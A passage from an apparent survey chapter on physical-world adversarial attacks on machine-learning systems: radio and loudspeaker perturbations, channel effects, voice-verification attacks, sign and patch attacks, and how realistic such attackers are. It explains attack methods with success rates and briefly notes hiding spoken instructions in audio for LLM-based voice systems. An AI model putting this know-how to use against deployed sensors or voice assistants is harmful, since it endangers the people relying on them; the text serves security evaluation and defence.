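When Li and colleagues chose the squares at random instead of using gradients, the score against the printed patch fell from 77.6 to 59.0. Wu and colleagues had already searched for the most damaging patch position in 2020, when they trained image classifiers on patches. Their method looks for one position in a picture of one object, and Li and colleagues argue that repeating such a search for every object in a street scene would take too much computing.

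The benefit of training on pixel changes also depended on the detector. On FCOS, it reduced the score against the printed patch from the undefended model's 53.9 to 29.9. On DN-DETR, it raised that score from 2.4 to 23.5, but the model detected almost nobody in either kind of patterned clothing. PBCAT scored 58.0 on FCOS and 56.3 on DN-DETR against the printed patch, but only 16.8 on DN-DETR against the repeating texture.

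Robustness to pixel changes thus carries over to placed objects partly and unpredictably, much as bounded training did for road-sensor forecasts. The infrared study also found partial protection, with standard adversarial training reducing that attack's success from 95% to 63%.

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT mainly on digital images. They also used four videos of people in patterned clothing, and the defended detector found the people in most frames. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually do worse in the physical world. That is often true of printed patterns, but not of every attack. Zimmer and colleagues compared simulated infrared light with photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp, and the attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of the simulated images and on all of the photographs.

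## Loudspeakers and radio transmitters: signals that must cross the air

A loudspeaker or radio transmitter adds a wave to those already reaching the receiver, whereas a sticker replaces part of a camera's image. With the added wave, an attacker can raise or lower every number the receiver records. This is close to what a direct-input attacker can do, and far more than a bag of phones can do to a crowd count. But the wave weakens and changes shape as it travels, so the attacker is limited by the device's power, and the effect of that power depends on where the device is placed.

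### What arrives at the receiver

Suppose the receiver would record the values $u_i$ from the legitimate signal alone. If the attacker sends the values $s_i$, the receiver records

$$r_i=u_i+h_i s_i+n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is noise and $h_i$ describes the channel, meaning everything that happens to the attacker's signal on the way. The perturbation is $\delta_i=h_i s_i$. The attacker chooses $s_i$ but not $h_i$. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, use this model for radio and limit the total power, $\sum_i|s_i|^2\le P$. Their $h_i$ are complex numbers, which record both how much the wave weakens and how far its peaks shift.

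Distance alone can make the attack require much more power. In free space, a transmitter's power spreads over a sphere whose area is $4\pi d^2$ at distance $d$. Doubling the distance quadruples the area, so the receiver gets a quarter of the power. If 1 milliwatt is enough at 10 metres, the attacker needs 4 milliwatts at 20 metres, 16 at 40 metres and 100 at 100 metres.

Buildings usually make a signal weaken faster with distance. Kim and colleagues represent a city by using an exponent of 2.7 instead of 2, which means that doubling the distance requires about 6.5 times the power. However, their printed formula applies the exponent to $h_i$, which multiplies the signal rather than its power. As printed, the formula would require 42 times the power to double the distance. Because they simulate only one distance, this would change the overall strength of the attack but not the comparison between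 methods. The formula can't reliably estimate an attacker's range, though, unless we know which version is right.

The four-input crowding model, with weights $w=(4,-3,2,1)$, shows what a power budget does to the choice of perturbation. With a perfect channel, the best signal is proportional to the weights, and it gains

$$\sqrt{P}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The FGSM perturbation at $\varepsilon=0.1$ has a total power of $4\times0.1^2=0.04$ and gains 1.0. With the same power, the transmitter gains $0.2\times\sqrt{30}\approx1.10$, because it can put more of that power into the important inputs. Doubling the transmitter's distance halves the gain to 0.55, since the gain is proportional to the wave's amplitude rather than its power. Restoring the original gain at that distance takes four times the power.

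Now suppose the channel flips the sign of the first value, as a delay of half a wavelength would, and reduces the third to a tenth of its size, so $h=(-1,1,0.1,1)$. The attacker's power is still 0.04.

| How the attacker treats the channel | Signal sent, in proportion | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $(4,-3,2,1)$ | −0.20 |
| Inverts it, dividing by each $h_i$ | $(-4,-3,20,1)$ | 0.29 |
| Matches it, multiplying by each $h_i$ | $(-4,-3,0.2,1)$ | 1.02 |

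If an attacker ignores the channel, the attack backfires. Inverting the channel delivers a perturbation of exactly the intended shape, but wastes most of the power on the one input that receives almost no signal. An attacker who matches the channel instead gives up on that input and loses very little by doing so.

### Editing a radio signal and transmitting one

Radios encode data in a wave in different ways, called modulations. A receiver that does not know which modulation a sender is using can identify it with a neural network. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, attacked such a network, first by editing its input and then through simulated transmission. They knew the network's weights in both cases.

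Editing the classifier's input with an FGSM perturbation that had a tenth of the signal's power pushed accuracy below random guessing. Ordinary noise needed about six times as much power to reduce accuracy that far. Flowers and colleagues also compared classifiers that read 128, 256 or 512 samples at a time. The 512-sample classifier was the most accurate when the perturbation was very weak, but the least accurate once the perturbation exceeded about 3% of the signal's power. A longer input lets in more of the attacker's energy, just as repeating the weights strengthened the direct-input attacker in the four-input model.

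In the transmission tests, the attacker is the sender, who perturbs the signal before transmitting it so that an eavesdropper can't recognise the modulation but a friendly receiver still gets the message. For BPSK, the simplest modulation tested, a perturbation with 16% of the signal's power fooled an eavesdropper with very clear reception nearly every time. With the same perturbation, an eavesdropper whose noise was a tenth of the signal's power still recognised the modulation 20% of the time. To bring that close to zero, the sender had to raise the perturbation to 40% of the signal's power, and then transmit about two and a half times as strongly overall to keep the friendly receiver's error rate the same.

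Small mismatches also weakened the attack. The classifier processes the signal in blocks, and the sender cannot control where each block starts. When the perturbation had 6% of the signal's power, starting the block four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. A tuning error of 0.1% of the receiver's sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10%. The classifier had learned to handle both errors in normal signals, but the perturbation had not been designed to work despite them.

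A perturbation would be harder to keep aligned with the signal if it came from a separate transmitter. When both leave the same antenna, they travel together and stay aligned. Flowers and colleagues define the case of a separate device and point out that its perturbation would have to work at any time shift, but they leave testing this case to others.

Kim and colleagues simulated that separate device against a similar classifier, which distinguishes eleven modulations. Their comparison is the closest to a test of access alone, since the attacker has the weights throughout. They took an earlier attack, designed as if the attacker could write to the receiver's input, and sent it through a realistic channel. At low power, this attack barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, while an attack of equal power that matched the channel reduced it greatly. Inverting the channel worked poorly compared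 with matching it, as in the four-input example.

An attacker who knows every weight in a model can still fail for lack of knowledge about the physical surroundings. Kim and colleagues call their strongest attacker white-box, but that attacker knows the exact channel and the exact signal at the receiver as well as the model. They then remove these advantages one at a time. An attacker who knew the channel but not the current signal, and worked from a collection of other signals, did better than attackers who knew only how channels vary on average. At high power, this attacker also beat one who knew both the signal and the channel but used a method that inverted the channel. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the channel matters more than knowing the input.

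It is hard for the attacker to measure the channel to a receiver that only listens, because the receiver sends nothing back. The channel also differs from place to place. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another, even though both received the same broadcast. Designing a single perturbation for both receivers worked better than adding together two designed separately.

All of these attacks assume that the perturbation arrives exactly in step with the legitimate signal. This is a generous assumption for a device across the street, which has to predict both when the signal will arrive and what it will contain. In the earlier tests, an offset of four samples was enough to greatly reduce the sender's success.

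Kim and colleagues propose randomised smoothing as a defence. It adds random noise to the training data and, in use, classifies several noisy copies of each signal. It suits this attacker in one respect, because its mathematical guarantee is based on the total size of the perturbation, as a limit on received power is, rather than on the change to each value. In one example, the classifier gave the right answer on 14 of 20 noisy copies and the attacker's answer on the other 6. This majority was too small to pass a statistical test at 95% confidence, so the system gave no answer. In another example, the classifier was right on all 20 copies. But the test shows only that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance in the added noise, and a strong enough perturbation could make the classifier give the same wrong modulation for all 20.

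### When the channel is itself the input

Wi-Fi devices estimate how the channel alters each frequency they use, and software can read these estimates to detect nearby movement or interference. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect jamming in factories, where a jammer could block a sensor's warning that a machine is failing. The system reads 3,328 numbers at a time. In tests, it detected every known kind of jamming and 97.1% of the new kinds, with false alarms on 0.4% of normal traffic.

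The attacker wants to jam the link without setting off the detector, but jamming adds energy to the measurements the detector uses. Bouferroum and colleagues give the attacker all the weights but limit the perturbation to what they consider physically possible. After each gradient step, they keep the change close to the noise level, smooth over time, and similar at neighbouring frequencies. At every strength tested, fewer than 2% of gradient attacks evaded detection under these limits. The strongest published attack generator for such measurements evaded detection less than 5% of the time on average.

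These rates were measured under the three limits, so they do not show that the detector would resist someone who edits its input freely. They also do not quite show how it would perform against a real transmitter. The attack still edits the input directly, and a change can satisfy all three limits even if no radio in the room could produce it. A real transmitter, however, can exceed the noise level if its owner accepts a higher risk of discovery. Bouferroum and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to the detector's two stages, whose gradients point the attack in opposite directions. Ali and colleagues gave a similar explanation when gradient attacks failed against their crowd-flow detector, and then defeated the detector with a different method of attack.

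### Speech played in a room

A perturbation in an audio file fed directly to a speech system arrives exactly as the attacker designed it. If the file is played aloud instead, the loudspeaker distorts the sound, background noise mixes with it, and the walls add echoes. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) identifies these as the main reasons that attacks on voice recognition fail over the air.

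Echoes do more than blur the sound. Suppose a room returns one echo, half as strong as the original and one sample late, so the microphone records

$$r_t=s_t+0.5\,s_{t-1}.$$

If the attacker plays $+1,-1,+1,-1$, the microphone records $+1,-0.5,+0.5,-0.5$. After the first sample, the echo has removed half the amplitude and three quarters of the power. If the attacker plays $+1,+1,+1,+1$, the microphone records $+1,+1.5,+1.5,+1.5$, so the echo has strengthened the signal. The room in this example therefore weakens rapid variations and strengthens slow ones, and a perturbation optimised for a file may depend on the variations that the room weakens.

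A room's impulse response lists all its echoes, with the delay and strength of each. An attacker who knows the impulse response can include it in the optimisation, so that the gradient accounts for the room. An attacker who does not know it can average over many rooms. This is Expectation over Transformation again, applied to rooms instead of viewing angles.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, tested a loudspeaker attack on software that confirms a caller's identity by voice. Some banking apps ask the user to read out random text, so an attacker cannot prepare a recording in advance. In this attack, a person reads the text aloud while a laptop nearby plays a short perturbation on repeat, and the software identifies the person as someone else. The attacker has the weights of the identity model but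 knows nothing about the two other checks, for replayed recordings and for wrong words.

With audio files, the attack succeeded 98.65% of the time between speakers of the same gender and 96.40% between speakers of different genders. The perturbation was faint, with less than half a percent of the voice's power in the same-gender tests. In a meeting room, the attack succeeded every time between two men with the microphone 1.7 metres from the speaker. Random noise with the same peak level never succeeded.

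Sending the signal through the air still made the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues measured the room's impulse response beforehand, which an attacker could do only with access to the room. When they modelled echoes, they also raised the bound on the perturbation from 0.03 to 0.05, which allows up to 2.8 times the power. The room tests were also smaller, with three volunteers compared with 40 speakers in the file tests. If each of the two men read all 15 test sentences, the perfect score is based on 30 attempts.

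The score also covers only the identity check. Recordings of the attack passed the replay check 67.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for earlier attacks, which play the whole altered voice through a loudspeaker. A live voice helps because the microphone records it directly, and only the perturbation comes from a loudspeaker.

Other attacks lost much more of their success rate when played over the air. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that a 2020 attack by Li and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time with files and 50% over the air, even though it modelled the room's echoes. They give success rates of 95.1% and 50% for TimbreAdv, a 2025 attack, although they describe it as robust to playback. A 50% success rate could still be dangerous if the system allows several tries. Three independent attempts would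 succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but attempts in the same room with the same loudspeaker would probably tend to fail together.

Some of the survey's higher figures for physical attacks come from tests that were less physical than its listing suggests. The survey lists *AS2T* among physical over-the-air attacks, with a success rate of up to 98.5%, but its text gives that rate for white-box settings, and Chen and colleagues describe their over-the-air evaluation as simulated. The simulation covers different rooms, devices and noise levels, which is more variety than one meeting room offers, but it reproduces only the loudspeaker distortions that its designers included.

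Attacks on speech recognition, which identifies the words rather than the speaker, lose effect in a similar way when played aloud. *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World* (2022) describes a test in which one tablet played speech, another played the perturbation, and a phone recorded the mixture. The attack builds its noise from phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Moving from audio files to playback weakened it less than the attacks it was compared with, perhaps because a room that preserves speech also preserves noise structured like speech.

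Kamel and colleagues make the same argument about cloned voices, which they consider more robust to playback than small perturbations because echoes rarely destroy the features that make a voice recognisable. The argument may also apply to the newest voice systems, which connect an audio encoder to a large language model. An attacker could hide a spoken instruction in the audio, and it would survive wherever the words remain intelligible. Kamel and colleagues say research on such attacks is only just beginning.

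### How precise the timing has to be

The survey also claims that a timing error of less than a millisecond can ruin an adversarial perturbation. It offers no measurement, and the experiments suggest that the claim depends on how the perturbation is designed. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so half a millisecond is eight samples, enough to misalign a perturbation fitted sample by sample to one recording. Zhang and colleagues could not time their perturbation that precisely, because they could not predict exactly when a person would start each word. They optimised one perturbation over 15 recordings of different sentences, and it also worked on sentences outside that set. An attacker can therefore do without precise timing, but only by using a perturbation that works reasonably well at many moments rather than perfectly at one.

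Timing becomes harder to avoid when two devices send the same perturbation. Two phones that enter a map cell in the same half-hour always add two to its count. Two waves can add up to anything from nothing to four times the power of one. If both arrive equally strong and one lags by an angle $\varphi$, where 360° is a full cycle, the received power relative to a single device is

$$|1+e^{i\varphi}|^2=2+2\cos\varphi.$$

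| Lag | Received power, relative to one device | Delay for a 1 kHz tone | Delay for a 2.4 GHz radio wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 2 | 0.25 ms | 0.10 ns |
| 120° | 1 | 0.33 ms | 0.14 ns |
| 180° | 0 | 0.50 ms | 0.21 ns |

If two equally strong signals arrive more than 120° out of phase, the attack is weaker than it would be with one device. A difference in path length of about 11 centimetres is enough to cause a 120° shift in a 1 kHz tone, and about 4 centimetres is enough for a 2.4 GHz radio wave, which is in a band that Wi-Fi uses. Even with perfectly synchronised transmitters, an attacker could lose the whole benefit if one of them were nudged or if someone opened a door and changed the reflections. For a 100 Hz sound the limit is more than a metre, so two loudspeakers might strengthen the low-frequency parts of a perturbation while cancelling some of the high-frequency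 ones.

If the attacker cannot control the lag between two equal devices, the received power averages twice that of one device, so the second device adds only its own power. A single transmitter with twice the power would do as well on average, and its signal would not be cancelled by a second device. With $K$ equal devices, perfect timing gives $K^2$ times the power of one, while random timing gives $K$ times on average.

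A second transmitter can still help because of its position. In free space, halving the distance to the receiver strengthens the received signal as much as quadrupling the transmit power, and it requires no synchronisation if the nearer device works alone. A device in another place also has a different channel. In the example with $h=(-1,1,0.1,1)$, the first transmitter hardly reaches input 3, but a second one might reach it easily, and the two could divide the inputs between them. If the two devices send on different frequencies, their waves do not cancel, but each still has to stay aligned with the victim's signal. The attacker also has to learn both channels.

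## Is the placed-device attacker the more realistic one?

Cameras, road loops and microphones have to be where the public can reach them, while the computers that process their readings are protected by passwords and locked doors. An attacker with a lamp or a bag of phones doesn't have to break into anything. This is why Ali and colleagues call their direct-input attacker, who needs access to the model's input pipeline, a worst case.

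An attacker who does break into the system has less reason to use a perturbation. The intruder in the opening example could enter a false forecast or send the order to close the station without computing any gradients. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the same point about medical scans. An attacker could alter a scan so that a classifier reports a cancer that isn't there, but changing the diagnosis in the patient's record would be easier. Someone who puts a lamp beside the road has no such shortcut, because the lamp affects the car only through the camera and the model, so it helps that attacker to know how the model will respond.

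However, physical attacks have crude alternatives too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works at any distance and in any light, which most stickers do not. Similarly, someone who wants to empty a station could set off a fire alarm instead of moving 1,000 phones.

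A subtle attack sometimes serves the attacker better than a crude one. Human drivers will notice a missing sign and may report it, whereas infrared light leaves no trace once the attacker switches off the lamp. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. But they looked for a real system where the attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

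### Where the attacker gets the weights

A white-box attacker who places phones still needs a copy of the model. If the only way to get one is to break into the city's computers, this attacker is hardly more realistic than one who breaks in to change the model's input directly.

Raff and colleagues judge the probability of a white-box attack that tricks a model into a wrong answer to be about zero, but they did not measure it. They expect such attacks mainly after a breach, and they argue that a person who knows everything about a system has easier ways to do harm. But the easier ways they describe, such as editing a medical record, require write access, which someone with only a copy of the weights doesn't have. Their definitions blur the difference between knowledge and access, because they define white-box attackers by what the attackers know and black-box attackers partly by where the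 attackers can change the data.

An attacker can learn how a model works in several ways without write access to the system that uses it. Some companies publish their models, and others ship them inside products. In one case that Raff and colleagues review, attackers could reverse-engineer a list of trusted files from the antivirus product Cylance, then insert pieces of text from that list into malicious files to make the product pass them as harmless. In another, a face-recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone through a badly configured web service.

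A leaked copy of the model also remains usable after the company closes the security hole, while any write access ends. The company can make the copy out of date by retraining the model. Raff and colleagues suggest doing this regularly, for example every quarter, to weaken attacks designed on an older version. This would affect slow attackers most. Weckert took more than a year to assemble his 99 phones, and a city that retrained every quarter would have replaced its model about four times by then.

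An attacker without a copy of the model has to train a substitute, as Zhang's attacker does. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks based on imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The sign attacks on commercial cars succeeded much less often. White-box results for placed devices are therefore realistic for models that are public or have leaked, but they probably overstate the danger for other models.

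### Changing inputs without devices

The argument that an intruder could simply change the output assumes that one organisation holds both the data and the model. Suppose a phone company sells its counts to the city. A dishonest employee there can change the counts but not the city's forecast, so a carefully chosen perturbation is worth the effort. This attacker needs no phones and doesn't have to go near the station. An attacker can also use emulated phones to change a navigation service's inputs without putting any hardware on the street.

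In some fields, attackers normally control the model's input directly. Gilmer and colleagues give the examples of a spammer, who writes the whole email, and a malware author, who controls the whole file. It would make no sense to call a placed-device attacker more realistic against a spam filter. People who illegally stream a boxing match also choose every pixel they upload, and get past automatic copyright checks by cropping the picture or filming a television screen.

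Even so, insiders and suppliers rarely have the unlimited access that a direct-input test assumes. Suppose the city adds up counts from two phone companies, which record 600 and 400 phones in one district. An employee of the smaller company can replace the 400 with any number, so they can raise the total as far as they like but can't bring it below 600. The city could also compare the two companies' figures, and the company might identify the employee from its own logs. This attack is plausible, but none of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues review involves false traffic or crowd data from a supplier.

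These attackers fall between the intruder and the phone carrier. An evaluation that tests only those two may miss a supplier who controls only a third of the inputs but controls those completely.

### When a direct-input test covers devices

Whoever the attacker is, direct-input tests have the practical advantage of being quick to run, and anyone can repeat them without waiting for the same weather. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed two attacks on a malware detector. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one list of features, while an attack that modified a real file took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 examples take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with real files.

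Researchers also defend direct-input tests as a worst case. If a model withstands an attacker who can change every number, the argument goes, it will withstand one who can only move phones. Let $B$ be the set of perturbations that the test allows, $F$ the feasible set of the placed-device attacker, and $L(\delta)$ the damage that a perturbation causes. If $F$ lies entirely inside $B$, then

$$\max_{\delta\in F}L(\delta)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in B}L(\delta).$$

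The inequality can fail when $F$ is partly outside $B$, as with the 30 phones that closed the station. Even when $F$ is inside $B$, PGD may not find the maximum on the right-hand side. If the true maximum is 1.0 but PGD finds only 0.5, devices that cause damage of 0.8 will exceed the test's estimate of the worst case.

A direct-input test therefore limits what devices can do only under four conditions:

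- The allowed changes include everything that the devices can produce.
- The search comes close to the worst of those changes, or an engineer proves a limit on the damage.
- The test measures the harm that the attacker wants, such as the error at one station.
- The test covers the occasions that the attacker would choose.

Weak searches have misled researchers many times. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later proved less robust than their inventors reported. One warning sign, which they call hardness inversion, is that a model seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. This should not happen, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

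If the phones in Ali and colleagues' device-budget experiment could do nothing that the direct-input attackers couldn't, the unexpectedly low losses point to a fault in one of the tests.

When the attacker strikes matters because the results of direct-input tests are usually averages over randomly chosen inputs. Suppose a perturbation closes the station in 5% of half-hours. A city that makes 48 forecasts a day is then vulnerable two or three times a day. An attacker who can recognise those moments, perhaps because they come just before the evening rush, can wait for one and succeed close to 100% of the time.

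Experiments confirm that a model can pass a bounded test and fail badly outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits even when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.3. They changed only the background, by any amount, leaving the digits easy to read, and the model resisted none of these attacks.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested adversarial training with PGD against patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition and cover 6.5% of the picture. The best of these models recognised fewer than 40% of faces under a strong attack, and its accuracy on normal faces dropped by about 20 percentage points. Against stickers on stop signs, the best adversarially trained model was less than 50% accurate. The same training worked much better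 against the small pixel changes it was designed for, which suggests that the main problem was the mismatch between the attacks used in training and those used in testing.

A direct-input test can match physical attacks better if its designers base it on the object an attacker would place. Wu and colleagues drew the frames and stickers onto digital pictures and ignored printing errors and changes of viewpoint, so their attacker is somewhat stronger than a person with real stickers. They then trained models against a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker could fill with any pattern and place anywhere. These models were far more robust to the frames and stickers than models trained with PGD. The rectangle does not cover other physical attacks, such as a lamp that changes the brightness of a whole sign.

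Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for signs that cheap tests will carry over to realistic attacks. Training on unrealistic examples protected a botnet detector, which looks for traffic from hijacked computers, against realistic ones. It helped a text classifier only a little and a malware detector not at all. They explain the difference by comparing the direction and size of the perturbations. To compare sizes across different kinds of data, they divide the length of each perturbation by the distance from the original input to the nearest real example of the class that the attacker wants:

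$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\text{distance to the nearest real example of the target class}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the input half that distance. In the malware experiments, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in different directions from the realistic ones and were much less aggressive. An engineer could make the same comparison before relying on PGD as a quick test. Simulating a few dozen phone routes would show whether PGD changes the same inputs by similar amounts.

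### How attackers behave in practice

If real attackers used gradients, there should be some record of it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

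This evidence is weaker than it seems because the sample contains only pages for which the detector's output was uncertain. It would miss a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector passed it with high confidence. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary error. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

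Raff and colleagues' more recent review supports the same conclusion. They took cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and added well-known studies presented as practical. Criminals made money in only one of the eight cases. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues class this as a black-box attack. The two cases that most resemble a placed-device attack were academic experiments. In one, researchers stuck a printed pattern on a hat to confuse face recognition. The other was the loudspeaker attack on voice verification.

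So the records don't support the idea that attackers prefer placed devices to direct input. They show people using whatever method is simple, as Weckert did with his handcart.

Attackers may also lack the access that gradient methods need. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model nor send it test queries. It considers simple changes made without feedback the most practical attack. This supports its case against expensive defences, but a defence that ignores gradients must still handle attackers who search in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who tries random changes and keeps the best, much like the attacker with the infrared lamp.

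Skill can replace computation as well. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries underestimates the effort behind an attack, because it leaves out people's time.

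### Access, likelihood and harm

People who call an attacker realistic may mean that someone could carry out the attack, that someone probably will, or that it would do serious damage. The placed-device attacker has a clear advantage only in access, and only against systems that sense public places. Access is one factor among several:

$$\text{expected harm}=P(\text{access})\times P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success})\times\text{harm}.$$

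Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder gets into the city's computers in a given year, a 1% chance that the intruder then attacks the forecast through its inputs, and a 90% chance that the attack works. The overall chance is 0.009%. Someone carrying phones is certain to have access to the streets, but if there is only a 0.1% chance that anyone tries and a 10% chance that the attack works, the overall chance is 0.01%. Access is a hundred times as likely for the person with phones, yet the two attacks are almost equally likely to succeed in that year. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published real ones for crowd forecasts.

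The likelihood of an attempt depends on motive. Zhang suggests an attacker might want to make a rival road look slow, clear a route, or send drivers past a particular place. A few devices might achieve these modest goals.

The worst harm may require more access than placing devices provides. For a crowd forecast, missing a real crush would be more dangerous than predicting a false one. An intruder who can change the input could hide the crush by lowering the counts, whereas someone carrying extra phones would have to find places where those phones make the model expect fewer people at the station.

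A wrong output also has to get through the rest of the system before it harms anyone. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, where an attacker must get past several layers. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that research on attacks against models and research on failures of whole systems have developed largely separately. A high success rate against a sign classifier is therefore weak evidence of how often a car would crash.

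Likelihood and harm together determine how much a defence is worth. Raff and colleagues compare a normal model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others. If a share $p$ of the inputs are attacks, and an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice when

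$$z<\frac{p\,k\,A}{1-p+p\,k}.$$

In their example, the normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. The robust model may then lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. A city that makes a decision every half hour, or 17,520 a year, and suffers one attack in that year could accept a loss of only about 0.005 points. If that one attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to about 5 points. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the robust model, which can be high.

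### What an evaluation should state

Studies often omit the facts needed for such estimates. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

The table lists what an evaluation should state, with entries for two of the attacks described earlier. The crowd-flow entries refer to the experiment with limited numbers of phones.

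| What to state | Phones against a crowd forecast (Ali and colleagues) | Infrared lamp against a sign classifier (Zimmer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Architecture and weights | No weights |
| Read access | The model's inputs | The classifier's score for each possible sign |
| Write access | Higher counts, by moving phones | Brightness of the sign in the camera's picture |
| Device count | 500 to 15,000 phones, simulated | One lamp |
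| Reachable locations | All 1,024 cells, with no allowance for travel | One sign, 2 metres from the lamp |
| Cost | Not given | Under $50, and less than a minute to set up |
| Duration | The same change in every half-hour | One approach by a car, about 3.6 seconds from 30 metres at 30 km/h |
| Local target | None, because the loss covers the whole map | One stop sign, read as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames at 30 km/h |
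| Detection | Tested with CaV-detect, but not for whether people would notice | Invisible to drivers; with a check on the sign's shapes, attacks still succeeded on 25% of images from a moving car |
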